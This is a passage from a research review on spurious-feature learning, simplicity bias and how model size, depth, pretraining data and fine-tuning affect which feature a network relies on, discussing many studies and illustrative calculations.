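Qiu and colleagues analyzed each stage of learning separately. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed a two-layer ReLU network through a whole training run. The intended feature was the exclusive-or of two inputs, and the spurious feature was a single third input. They proved that the network learns the spurious feature first and exponentially fast. The network's confidence on examples where the two features agree then suppresses learning of the exclusive-or.

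If the share of disagreeing examples, q, shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs, d, grows, the network ends up almost perfectly accurate when the features agree and almost always wrong when they disagree. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the exclusive-or alone.

For a fixed q, LaBonte and Muthukumar give simulations and a simplified calculation for one unit, but no full proof. In the simulations, the network could eventually learn the exclusive-or if q was large enough, and it kept the spurious feature in separate units. The table shows the results of Qiu and colleagues' formula and the simplified calculation for several values of q. The calculation for the last column starts after the network has learned the spurious feature and assumes a learning rate of 0.05 and an initial strength of 0.01 for the intended feature.

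| Share of examples where the features disagree | Gradient toward the intended feature, relative to unrelated features | Training steps until the intended feature overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | about 250 |
| 1% | 4% | about 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | about 8,100 |
| 0 | 0 | never |

The step counts are only illustrative, but they show why a network could seem to prefer the spurious feature after a short training run when it is just slow to learn the other one. If networks of different sizes learn at different speeds, comparing them after the same number of steps could produce a size trend that longer training would remove.

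The proof gives the same outcome for widths from a power of log d up to a power of d. So when disagreements are rare enough, a wider network still learns the spurious feature, at least for large d. The proof doesn't establish whether width speeds up or slows down recovery when disagreements are more common.

### The amount of data

More training data can also move a network from one feature to the other, and this is easily confused with an effect of model size. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe learning as choosing the rule that minimizes the total number of bits needed to state the rule and correct its errors on the training labels. A complex rule takes more bits to state, but that number doesn't grow with the dataset, while the number needed to correct errors does.

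Suppose the spurious rule is right 85% of the time and the intended rule 90%. Encoding the labels takes about 0.61 bits per example with the spurious rule and 0.47 with the intended one. If the intended rule takes 500 more bits to state (an invented figure), it gives the shorter total message only after about 3,550 examples. If the two rules are equally predictive, the spurious rule gives the shorter message however many examples there are.

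Kasetty and colleagues found that networks trained on a partly synthetic benchmark switched features in the same order as an ideal learner of this kind. They also point out that more data can hurt, because it may justify learning a complex feature that is itself unreliable. If a larger network needed only 250 extra bits to express the intended rule, it would switch after about 1,775 examples instead of 3,550. The two networks would then follow different features with 2,500 examples, but the same feature with 1,000 or 10,000. Comparing network sizes at a single amount of data could easily miss this effect.

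### Two predictions about size

These theories support opposite predictions about larger networks. Hermann and colleagues' depth result suggests that simplicity bias grows with depth, so deeper networks should follow the easier feature more often. The other prediction is that greater capacity makes hard features easier to learn, because a larger network has more units to spare. Qiu and colleagues note that units devoted to the spurious feature use up part of the network, so a small network may never learn the intended feature.

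Both predictions could be right. The first is about how P(g, N), the probability of following the intended feature, changes with size when the ease gap g is fixed, and the second is about how g itself changes with size. A larger network might have a smaller ease gap but respond more strongly to it, and its behaviour could then shift in either direction.

| Test | If depth strengthens simplicity bias | If capacity makes hard features cheaper |
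|---|---|---|
| Train networks of several sizes on each feature separately | The ease gap need not change | The ease gap shrinks as size grows |
| Adjust the data so that every network has the same ease gap, then run a conflict test | Deeper networks follow the easier feature more often | Size makes no difference |
| Widen the network without adding layers | Little change | The ease gap shrinks |
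| Make the intended feature the easier one | Deeper networks follow the intended feature more often | The intended feature loses some of its advantage |

The last test is especially useful because the two predictions differ on whether a larger network is more likely to learn the intended feature. If deeper networks simply favour whichever feature is easier, depth should help when the intended feature is the easier one. If capacity mainly makes hard features easier to learn, a larger network should favour the intended feature less strongly over a complex spurious one.

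Existing results don't settle the question. Hermann and colleagues varied depth on a fixed dataset, but they didn't hold fixed the difference in how easy the two features were to learn. The amplified feature may have been even easier to learn, relative to the other, for deeper networks than for shallow ones. To tell whether this explains the effect of depth, they would have needed to measure how quickly each network learned each feature alone.

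Their data generator could provide a better test. An experimenter could nest the intended feature to several depths, train networks that vary separately in width and depth, and measure the ease gap for each. Starting without any examples on which the two features disagree would also prevent large networks from memorising them, a possibility raised in research on overparameterization and minority groups. The result would still apply only to networks trained from scratch. Pretrained language models have learned many features before fine-tuning begins, so depth may affect them differently.

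## Pretraining studies: when models come to prefer the deeper rule

A network that starts from random weights has to learn both features from the training set, but a pretrained model may already prefer one before fine-tuning begins because of the large amount of text it was trained on. Warstadt and colleagues investigated separately how much pretraining text a model needs to represent a grammatical feature and how much it needs to start preferring that feature to a superficial one.

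### Twenty ambiguous tasks

They paired each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features, which gave 20 tasks.

| Linguistic features (intended) | Surface features (spurious) |
|---|---|
| The main verb ends in "-ing" | The sentence contains "the" |
| The sentence has an adjective | The sentence begins with "the" |
| The sentence has an irregular past-tense verb | "The" comes before "a" |
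| The sentence has a control construction | The sentence is in title case |
| | The sentence exceeds a set length |

"Sue is eager to sleep" contains a control construction, because Sue is both the one who is eager and the one who would sleep. "Sue is likely to sleep" looks the same but isn't a control construction, because "likely" doesn't describe Sue herself.

In each task, a model learned to classify sentences that had both features or neither. The test sentences came from different templates, and each had either only the linguistic feature or only the surface one. The test therefore covered both held-out cells of the grid, unlike the test that Lovering and colleagues used.

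The linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic labels on these test sentences. It is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic feature and −1 if it always follows the surface feature. When a model is equally accurate on both kinds of test sentence, the score is twice its accuracy minus 1, so 75% accuracy gives 0.5. A score of 0 is ambiguous because it can result from random guessing or from a rule that requires both features, since such a rule gives every test sentence the same answer.

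Warstadt and colleagues also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training set (about 10, 30 or 100 of 10,000 sentences) with disambiguating sentences, again of both kinds. The counterexamples in earlier experiments had only the spurious feature, so they ruled out fewer wrong rules, and the percentages aren't directly comparable.

### Early representation, late preference

The researchers pretrained versions of RoBERTa from scratch on samples of Wikipedia and self-published books. They trained 25 models on each of the three smaller samples and 10 on the largest, then kept the three from each group that best predicted new text. They fine-tuned these 12 models and the public RoBERTa-base a total of 3,471 times.

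Nearly all the models passed the control tasks, in which only one feature predicted the label, except that models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on adjectives and control constructions. The researchers excluded results from any model that scored below 0.7 on the relevant control task.

Preferences changed much later. The table shows how much disambiguating data each group needed before it began to favor the linguistic rule across the 20 tasks.

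| Pretraining words | Parameters | Disambiguating data at the switch | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 45 million | Switch incomplete even at 1% | more than 100 |
| 10 million | 125 million | 0.3% to 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | 125 million | 0.3% to 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 125 million | 0.1% to 0.3% | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | 125 million | Partway through the switch at 0% | none |

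A model pretrained on 10 million words could already detect irregular verbs and "-ing" main verbs reliably, but only RoBERTa-base often relied on linguistic features when no training data distinguished them from surface features. Even RoBERTa-base relied on the surface feature much of the time.

The preference also depended on which two features were paired. Most models ignored sentence length even when it predicted the label perfectly. Title case was much harder to override. When it competed with irregular verbs, the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 1% disambiguating data to follow the verbs reliably, while RoBERTa-base needed 0.1%. When the surface feature was the presence of "the", only RoBERTa-base usually followed the grammatical feature without disambiguating data.

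### What else changed with the data

According to the paper's appendix, the models pretrained on 1 million words have 6 layers and 45 million parameters, while all the others have 12 layers and 125 million. The smaller models' failure to complete the switch could therefore come from less text, fewer layers, narrower layers or some combination.

The models pretrained on 10 million words or more all have the same number of parameters, so model size can't explain why the switch came earlier. This part of the study is good evidence about the effect of pretraining data, but it doesn't test the effect of model size. The models with more text also tended to train for longer or on larger batches, so the amount of text wasn't the only difference between them. RoBERTa-base was also trained on news and other web text, so the last step in the table changes the kind of text as well as the amount.

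The controls also can't show whether more pretraining taught the models which features matter or just narrowed the ease gap. A control score of 0.7 corresponds to about 85% accuracy after training on thousands of unambiguous sentences. One model might need 50 sentences to reach that score and another 5,000, and both would pass. The researchers released the 12 models, so the minimum description length of each feature can be measured in them. That would show whether the ease gap shrank as pretraining grew from 10 million to 1 billion words.

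Later results on six of the 20 tasks make the trend look less regular. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words. The average linguistic bias score was −0.37 for RoBERTa-base and −0.24 for Llama 2, a far larger model trained on trillions of words. Two competition entries scored higher. ELC-BERT, trained on 100 million words, scored 0.10, and Contextualizer, which ordered its training text roughly from easy to hard, scored 0.24.

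Llama 2 and ELC-BERT also differed on individual pairs. When control constructions were paired with the presence of "the", Llama 2 scored 0.93 and ELC-BERT −0.51. When "-ing" main verbs were paired with the order of "the" and "a", Llama 2 scored −0.96 and ELC-BERT 0.97. Neither model consistently prefers grammar more than the other, so an average over six tasks mostly reflects which pairs the benchmark includes.

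### Layers, width and parameters

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, compared T5 models of different shapes that other researchers had pretrained on about 34 billion words of web text. Many were copies of T5-base with a single change, such as fewer layers or a smaller hidden size (the length of the vector that represents each token).

One task was to turn statements into questions. A model can turn "The dogs near the cat have eaten" into "Have the dogs near the cat eaten?" by moving either the first auxiliary verb (the linear rule) or the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule). The two rules gave the same answers on the training sentences but different answers on the test sentences. For "The dogs that have barked haven't eaten", the hierarchical rule gives "Haven't the dogs that have barked eaten?", while the linear rule gives "Have the dogs that barked haven't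 eaten?" The other task, turning active sentences into passive ones, had a similar ambiguity about which noun to move to the front.

Every model soon reached about 100% accuracy on new sentences like those it was trained on. On the conflict sentences, models with more parameters tended to do better, but the rank correlations were only 0.43 to 0.75, depending on the task and the measure. Mueller and Linzen then fitted a separate line for each way of adding parameters.

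| How the parameters were added | Slope of accuracy against parameter count |
|---|---|
| More layers | 0.70 |
| Wider feed-forward layers | 0.25 |
| Larger hidden size | 0.13 |

These slopes measure the gain in accuracy per parameter rather than per layer, because the horizontal axis is the parameter count, rescaled to the range of the accuracy scores. Adding parameters through depth improved accuracy nearly three times as much as adding the same number through feed-forward width, and more than five times as much as adding them through hidden size. A wide model with 4 layers in each half of the network had more parameters than a narrow one with 12, but it did only about as well on questions and significantly worse on passives.

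Mueller and Linzen also pretrained their own models on two small corpora, 5 million words of speech to children and about 10 million words of Wikipedia. The table shows the share of conflict questions that began with the right verb for some of these models.

| Layers in each half | Hidden size | Parameters | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 512 | 31 million | 49% | 8% |
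| 4 | 512 | 46 million | 58% | 35% |
| 8 | 256 | 23 million | 62% | 7% |
| 8 | 512 | 75 million | 73% | 46% |
| 8 | 1,024 | 268 million | 57% | 26% |
| 16 | 512 | 134 million | 70% | 48% |

The largest model here did worse than the one with 46 million parameters on both corpora. Going from 2 layers to 8 helped a lot, but going from 8 to 16 made almost no difference. The advantage of depth over width also depended on the text. The narrow 8-layer model did better than the 4-layer one after training on speech to children, but much worse than it after training on Wikipedia. Each configuration had only one pretraining run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

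Model size is therefore too coarse a variable for this question. Tripling a model's size by adding layers could have the opposite effect on which rule it follows from tripling it by widening the layers. The amount of data is also too coarse a variable, because the kind of text matters. The best model got over half the conflict questions right after 5 million words of speech to children, but it needed 100 million words of web text or 1 billion words of Wikipedia to do as well. Adding the speech to 100 million words of Wikipedia didn't help.

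The same test gives similar results for much larger models that learn from examples in a prompt. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, gave language models up to eight ambiguous examples and then a conflict sentence. CodeLlama, with 34 billion parameters and extra training on computer code, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on questions, and both did better than the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. The researchers attribute more of the variation to the pretraining text and later supervision than to size. The models differ in many ways besides size, so the comparison shows that size isn't decisive but doesn't isolate its effect.

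### Why depth might help here and hurt elsewhere

In the synthetic experiments, deeper networks relied more on the easier feature. One likely reason for the difference is that neither synthetic feature required extra layers, whereas finding the main verb requires working out which words belong to which clause. Mueller and Linzen suggest that successive layers could represent larger and larger parts of a sentence, in which case more layers would make the hierarchical rule easier to learn.

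The same results could also be explained another way: after 34 billion words, the hierarchical rule may already be easier for T5, and depth may only strengthen a preference for whichever rule is easier. Mueller and Linzen didn't measure how extractable either feature was. An experiment could test the two explanations by measuring how many bits the deep and shallow variants need to learn "which verb is first" and "which verb is main". The first explanation predicts that the gap between the two features changes with depth, while the second allows it to stay the same.

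Without pretraining, depth helps only up to a point. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers from scratch on the question task, using ten random seeds for each depth. Most runs at intermediate depths eventually learned the hierarchical rule, while very shallow and very deep networks rarely did. At the best depth, average accuracy on the conflict questions was below 40% when researchers would normally have stopped training, but it rose to at least 80% with much longer training. Researchers who stopped early could have concluded that transformers prefer the linear rule at every depth.

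Architectural changes other than size can also matter. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) found that transformers with attention modelled on a stack, a memory suited to nested structures, favoured hierarchical rules much more strongly than standard transformers did. The advantage varied by task.

### Learning scrambled languages

None of these experiments measures the ease gap itself across model sizes, but Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. They trained existing language models on about 10 million words of English and on versions of that text rearranged in ways no human language uses. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on the altered text than on an unaltered control for Qwen2.5 models of five sizes.

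| Alteration | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb marker moved four words along | 2.2% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 5.5% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Even-numbered tokens placed before odd | 13.3% | 12.9% | 12.7% | 12.1% | 10.1% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 21.8% | 22.3% | 22.4% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 33.6% | 35.2% | 36.7% | 39.4% | 39.3% |

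The gap was smaller in the largest model for all four rule-based alterations, but larger for random shuffling. Jia and colleagues' explanation is that a model can recover the original sentence's meaning by learning the rule, but no rule can undo a random shuffle. Larger models also make better use of word order in ordinary English, an advantage they lose when the order is random.

The title's claim is stronger than these figures support. From 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the rule-based gaps barely changed, and the gap for the fixed shuffle grew slightly. Most of the narrowing comes from the largest model. The study's comparison with GPT-2 shows bigger drops, but GPT-2 was trained on a tiny fraction of the text used to pretrain the newer models. The Qwen2.5 comparison is more informative about size because the study lists 18 trillion pretraining tokens for every model in that family.

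These percentages measure a difference in learnability, not a preference, because each model learned one version of English at a time and the two never competed to explain the same labels. A percentage gap in perplexity corresponds to a difference in loss per token at the end of training, which for the fixed shuffle fell from about 0.28 bits in the smallest model to 0.23 in the largest. This measure leaves out how quickly each model reached its final loss, which minimum description length would include. The results give modest support to the idea that complicated rules are relatively easy for large models to learn, but they don't show that a large model would learn such a rule when a simpler one also fits.

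### Can more static data remove a spurious feature?

An optimistic extrapolation from RoBERTa's late preference for grammar is that more pretraining will keep making the intended features easier to use until models adopt them by default. According to the causal confusion argument, however, a model trained only to predict a fixed dataset will use any correlation that improves its predictions, whether or not it reflects a cause, and scaling up doesn't change this.

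The argument depends on causes that the model can't observe. Return to Spanish and code, with invented figures. Suppose 90% of Spanish passages from a programming forum contain code, compared with 20% of Spanish passages from elsewhere, and the model isn't told where a passage came from. If 80% of the Spanish passages in training come from the forum, the best estimate that a Spanish passage contains code is

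0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%

In a new setting where only 10% come from the forum, the right figure is 27%. A larger model trained on the original mixture will still estimate 76%, only more precisely. More text from the same mixture won't help either, and text from other places will only change the average.

One objection is that a large model gets more information than the language alone. Formatting, vocabulary and topic may reveal the source, and a model that infers the source can give a different estimate for each one. The argument weakens as a model can reconstruct more of the hidden cause. Language models are also trained on a lot of text about causes and effects, including textbooks. But a model can represent such knowledge without using it, as the models with little pretraining did with grammar.

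Experiments on imitation, in which a system learns by copying recorded behaviour, give mixed evidence. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) compared methods that correct for a hidden variable with methods that use a spurious stand-in for it. Both kinds performed almost equally well during training, but when the distribution of the hidden variable changed, every uncorrected method fell to nearly 0% success. Training performance can therefore hide reliance on the stand-in, but the study didn't test whether a larger network would suffer less. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) trained models to play video games from more than 8,300 hours of recorded human play and found that causal reasoning improved with scale. That counts against the strong version of the argument, that no amount of scaling on recorded data helps.

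RoBERTa-base is a counterexample to the strong version too. It never acted in the world or received a label for grammar, yet it often didn't rely on a surface cue that predicted the labels perfectly. This may be because it was pretrained to fill in hidden words from the words around them, and a model that tracks grammatical structure does this better than one that only detects whether a sentence contains "the". Pretraining gave the model evidence that the fine-tuning data lacked. By the same reasoning, more pretraining should do little to make a model prefer an intended feature that doesn't help predict text, and it could strengthen the preference for a spurious feature that does.

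Pretraining may also do little about correlations that developers introduce afterwards. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied accidental patterns in the data used to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. If the coding examples happen to use formal language, a model may answer a formal question with code. The researchers traced several failures of Tülu 3, an open model, to patterns in its fine-tuning data. Later reinforcement learning didn't easily remove these correlations.

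## The same feature pairs compared across language models of different sizes

The most direct comparison across sizes comes from the study that introduced feature strength and compared Spanish code with English prose. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published it in August 2026. Most of the study uses one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, but an appendix repeats some of the comparisons on models with up to 32 billion parameters, which can show whether large models learn the same feature from each pair as a small one.

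### Thirty-seven features in 1,326 contests

Some of the 37 features are marks that a program can insert, such as a fixed opening sentence or an emoji. Others describe style, such as language or formality, or content, such as whether a passage states a falsehood or gives harmful advice. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 can fill all four cells of the grid. The researchers trained classifiers on each pair twice, once for each way the features can go together. For example, they trained classifiers to distinguish Spanish code from English prose, and then English code from Spanish prose.

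Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both classes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each passage had the right features. For each contest, the researchers fine-tuned the whole model to answer X or Y and trained two linear probes on the frozen model. The first probe used activations averaged over the passage, and the second used activations at the prompt's final token.

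The researchers scored each contest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. They averaged the log-odds over the two conflict cells to get a difference d(A, B), which is positive if the classifier follows feature A and negative if it follows B. They then fitted the features' strengths, s, so that

d(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

The fit uses least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors. Suppose language beats formality by 6 nats, formality beats lying by 4, and language beats lying by 13. No three strengths fit all these margins exactly, because 6 and 4 don't add up to 13. The best fit is about 6.3 for language, −0.7 for formality and −5.7 for lying, which predicts margins of 7, 5 and 12. Adding the same amount to every strength would leave these predictions unchanged, so only the differences between strengths are meaningful.

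To test the fit, the researchers left out one pair at a time and predicted its result from the rest. They predicted the winner correctly for 92.4% of pairs in fine-tuning and 96.5% in probing. Language and leetspeak (replacing some letters with digits) were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest.

The probe and fine-tuning strengths had a rank correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.87 on an earlier set of 21 features. The disagreement came mostly from the features added later, which were inserted marks and safety-related content. A comparison of model sizes that used only probes could therefore miss changes in those features.

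Giving each feature a single strength also fails to predict which one a model learns in some cases. When one class contained confident, happy passages and the other hedged, sad ones, the fine-tuned model learned to classify by mood. When the researchers instead paired confident with sad and hedged with happy, it learned to classify by confidence. They could not explain which pairs behave this way, but it happened almost only in fine-tuning.

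### Do the same features win in larger models?

The researchers retested 100 of the pairs on four other models and compared each model's ranking with Qwen3-1.7B's. The last column below converts the fine-tuning correlation into the share of feature pairs that the two models would put in opposite orders, assuming the strengths follow a bell curve.

| Model | Probe rank correlation | Fine-tuning rank correlation | Pairs in opposite order, fine-tuning |
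|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98–0.99 | 0.92 | about 12% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.98–0.99 | 0.87 | about 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98–0.99 | 0.86 | about 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.98–0.99 | 0.82 | about 19% |

The probe rankings barely changed, even with 19 times as many parameters. A calculation in the study helps explain why. Let **a** be the average change in the activations when the first feature is present, and **b** the change for the second. If the changes simply add up, a probe trained on passages with both features or neither will point in the direction **a** + **b**. A passage with only the first feature lies at (**a** − **b**)/2 from the midpoint between the classes, so its score is

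(**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**)/2 = (|**a**|² − |**b**|²)/2

The probe therefore relies on whichever feature shifts the activations more. Its ranking of features will be the same in small and large models if the same features cause the largest shifts in both. Leetspeak changes words throughout a passage, so it probably causes a large shift in any model.

The fine-tuning rankings changed more. Among the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the Qwen3 model's ranking was closest to that of Qwen3-1.7B. But Qwen3-32B's ranking was further from it than those of the smaller models from other families, which suggests that a large increase in size can reorder features about as much as a change of developer and pretraining text.

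That suggestion is tentative, because the confidence intervals are wide and the study doesn't report the correlation between two fine-tuning runs of the same model. If that correlation were only 0.85, a correlation of 0.82 would show almost no effect of size. Chance does affect fine-tuning here. For closely matched features, retraining sometimes changed which one the model learned, and about 40% of runs learned neither. The choice of 100 pairs is less likely to explain the lower correlation, because the probes ranked those pairs almost identically.

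### Safety-related features at 27 billion parameters

The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on contests between the safety-related features and the others. Every safety-related feature was stronger than in Qwen3-1.7B, though most still lost to most of the others. The increase was large for harmful advice and smaller for the rest, and the increases were generally weaker in the probes.

If a safety-related feature is the intended one, this is the study's clearest evidence that a larger model can be less inclined to follow the spurious feature. A system that screens advice for harm should respond to the harm, not to the writing style that accompanies it in training. A 27-billion-parameter model seems more likely than a small one to do so. When lying accompanies a writing style in the same way, the larger model seems at most slightly more likely to detect the lying.

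However, the larger model is also from a later generation (Qwen3.6 rather than Qwen3), and newer pretraining data or methods could have made harmful advice easier to recognise. Qwen3-32B would be a better comparison because it is from the same generation as the small model, but the study reports only its overall rank correlation, not the strength of each feature.

It is also unclear whether the ease gap changed or only the model's response to it, because the strengths come from contests between features, not from training on each feature alone. The probe results changed less, which may be because the larger model represents harmfulness about as prominently as the smaller one but uses it more. It is equally possible that averaging activations over a passage misses an improvement that matters in fine-tuning.

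Naming the intended feature in the prompt worked quite well at 27 billion parameters for all the safety-related features, including lying. It usually shifted the small model too.

### How a stable ranking can hide a changing gap

A rank correlation near 1 means that features stay in nearly the same order, but the distances between them can still change, as these invented strengths illustrate.

| | Small model | Large model |
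|---|---|---|
| Language | 9 | 6 |
| Formality | 2 | 3 |
| Harmful advice | −8 | 1 |

The features rank in the same order in both models, so the rank correlation is exactly 1, and language wins every contest. But its margin over harmful advice is 17 nats in the small model and only 5 in the large one. Getting the large model to follow harmfulness instead would probably need much less additional evidence, even though a conflict test would give the same winner for both models.

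The study includes a case where rankings were similar but margins differed, though the comparison was between training methods rather than model sizes. When Qwen3-1.7B learned the contests from examples in its prompt, its ranking agreed with the fine-tuning ranking about as well as the probes' ranking did, but the margins were about six times smaller.

The rank correlation can also fall when no gap has changed by much, because tiny changes can reorder features with almost equal strengths. So the correlation of 0.82 for Qwen3-32B could reflect a few large changes, like the one for harmful advice, or many small ones that hardly matter. A plot of each feature's strength in the 32-billion-parameter model against its strength in the small one would show which.

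In Qwen3-1.7B, the gap between two features, language and the presence of an argument, also depended heavily on which layer a researcher probed. Language was strong in the early and late layers but much weaker in the middle, while the presence of an argument showed the opposite pattern.

### The author's doubts

AI agents did most of the work, following a human's experimental designs. The study's author didn't review the code in detail and thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives about an 80% chance that the overall story is correct. The author worries most about the generated passages, which received only spot checks.

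Some simple explanations can be ruled out. Passage length predicted the winner only 53% of the time, and topic and paragraph layout did no better than chance. The winner-prediction rates were also measured on pairs not used in the fit. The results on model size are less certain. The write-up says in one place that the cross-model check covered all 37 features and in another that it covered the earlier 21, on which probes and fine-tuning agreed better. Even if it covered all 37, 100 pairs would compare each feature with only about five others.

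### Three sizes with the same fine-tuning data

Murray and colleagues traced accidental correlations in the open model Tülu 3 to its fine-tuning data. Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All three build on Llama 3.1 and share the same supervised fine-tuning data, and the rest of their training is similar, so comparing them isolates the effect of size better than comparing models from different developers.

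Murray and colleagues measured three correlations that the models had learned. Questions in Malay or Indonesian led to short answers, the phrase "Write a Python function" led to code with no introduction, and maths problems that included a character with a backstory led to solutions in one particular format. To measure each effect, they added the trigger to ordinary prompts and recorded how much more often the behaviour occurred. For the first correlation, they translated short English questions into Malay and counted the short answers in each language.

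All three correlations persisted at every size. The smallest model followed them most consistently, but the researchers saw no clear pattern across sizes. This is good evidence that a fiftyfold increase in parameters doesn't remove such correlations, but three correlations are too few to tell us much about whether size has a smaller effect.

It also provides little evidence about the ease gap, because nobody measured how easily each model could detect the triggers or the properties that should have determined the response. Even the smallest model can probably detect a phrase such as "Write a Python function" trivially, so a larger model could hardly find it easier. Size could still have made the intended distinction easier to detect, but the fine-tuning data did little to train the models to use it.

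### Competing evidence in models trained from scratch

The models in these two studies had already been trained on trillions of words. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) instead trained small transformers from scratch on invented causal systems, or "worlds", each with 5 to 12 variables. In the test worlds, raising one variable, X, raises another, Y, but a hidden factor pushes them in opposite directions, so high X goes with low Y in ordinary observations.

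The model read several records from a world and then predicted Y after someone set X to a given value. Some records were observations, and others were experiments in which someone had set X. A model that followed the observations would predict that raising X lowers Y, while one that followed the experiments would get the direction right. One model was trained and tested with both kinds of record, and another with experiments only.

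Xun did this with models of 25 million and 930 million parameters and tested every model on the same 50 worlds. A prediction counted as flat if the slope of Y against X was within 0.05 of zero. The last column is the number of reversed worlds divided by the number that were either correct or reversed.

| Records | Parameters | Correct | Flat | Reversed | Reversed, leaving out flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
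| Experiments only | 25 million | 41 | 5 | 4 | 9% |
| Experiments only | 0.93 billion | 14 | 33 | 3 | 18% |
| Both kinds | 25 million | 18 | 13 | 19 | 51% |
| Both kinds | 0.93 billion | 12 | 18 | 14 | 54% |

The large model with both kinds of record gave readable answers for only 44 worlds and reversed the effect in 31.8% of them, compared with 6% for the large model that saw only experiments. Adding observations therefore led to more reversals at both model sizes. But the larger models predicted much weaker effects, with the average size relative to the true effect falling by a factor of 4.4 with experiments only and 2.3 with both kinds of record.

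Xun argues that only scale-free measures such as reversal rates, not raw effects, can be compared across sizes. That is mostly right, but the reversal rate isn't entirely scale-free here because both sizes used the same threshold of 0.05. When all the slopes shrink, more count as flat, which lowers the reversal rate even if the model's preference hasn't changed. Leaving out the flat worlds reduces this problem, and the share of reversals with both kinds of record then stays at about half.

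The small and large models reversed worlds at a similar overall rate, but the worlds they reversed were mostly different. Of 17 worlds that the small model reversed and the large one could be scored on, the large model reversed only six, about as many as expected by chance. Across all the worlds, the slopes in the two models had a rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.87 for two small models trained with different random seeds.

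Size may not be the cause. Both sizes trained for 20,000 steps, which may have been too few for the larger one, and the larger one used half the learning rate. The figure of 0.87 comes only from the smaller size. If two large models with different seeds disagreed just as much, the correlation of 0.08 would mostly reflect noise in slopes that were already close to zero.

The two kinds of evidence weren't equally predictive in training either. Most training queries concerned variables without a hidden common cause, so observations usually supported the correct answer. The experiment is therefore closer to a test with a partly reliable spurious feature than to one where both features always predict the correct answer.

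### Asking models for a feature directly

Another way to compare sizes is to ask models, without fine-tuning, to state a feature's value. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero, 2025) did this with five models of 3 to 120 billion parameters, using descriptions of planning problems such as packing items into bins. The easy features, such as a bin's capacity, were mostly stated in the text. Medium features needed a little work, such as finding the heaviest item, and hard ones needed a calculation, such as averaging the weights.

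The table shows by how many percentage points the share of answers within 1% of the correct value rose each time the number of parameters doubled.

| Input format | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard file | 5.7 | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| Computer code | 0.0 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary language | no change, already at the maximum | 4.6 | 4.1 |

Increasing model size helped most with features of medium difficulty in all three formats. This suggests that when an easy feature competes with a medium one, the gap in ease between them would be smaller in a larger model. The gap between a medium feature and a hard one might grow.

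Part of this pattern comes from the percentage scale. Suppose a larger model raises the log-odds of a right answer by 1 for every feature. Accuracy then rises from 50% to 73% on a medium feature, from 95% to 98% on an easy one, and from 5% to about 13% on a hard one. The medium feature gains the most percentage points, although the log-odds rose equally for all three. Da Ros and colleagues also measured the average error relative to its mean for each kind of feature. On that scale, medium features still improved more than hard ones in two formats, but hard features improved slightly more in ordinary language.

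On medium features of the bin-packing problems in the standard format, the larger Llama model answered direct questions much more accurately than the smaller one, but linear probes were no more accurate on the larger model. The average error of the answers fell from 508 in the 3-billion-parameter model to 88 in the 70-billion-parameter one, while the probe's error was about 3 in the smaller model and 5 in the larger. The probe may partly have exploited regularities in the set of problems, as Da Ros and colleagues point out, so its low error doesn't show that the model had computed the maximum.

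The five models also differ in type, not only in size. Three are Llama models that answered immediately, and two are gpt-oss models that reasoned first and often declined to answer about hard features. Most importantly, no two features in the study predicted the same labels, so it measures what models can report rather than which feature they would rely on.

### What could explain the different results

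The Redwood rankings mostly carried over to larger models, but the results for individual worlds in Xun's experiment did not. Pretraining is one plausible reason for the difference. Models that have learned from similar text tend to pick up similar regularities, even when their designs differ. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports correlations of at least 0.93 between models with three different architectures from early in pretraining. A fine-tuned model starts with those shared regularities, whereas a model trained from scratch on invented worlds learns everything from the task.

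The correlations of 0.82 and 0.08 also aren't directly comparable as measures of stability, because they come from ranking different kinds of items. The ranking of 37 features includes pairs as lopsided as leetspeak and lying, which raise the correlation between almost any two models. The invented worlds all pose the same type of problem, so they differ less and their ranking changes more easily.

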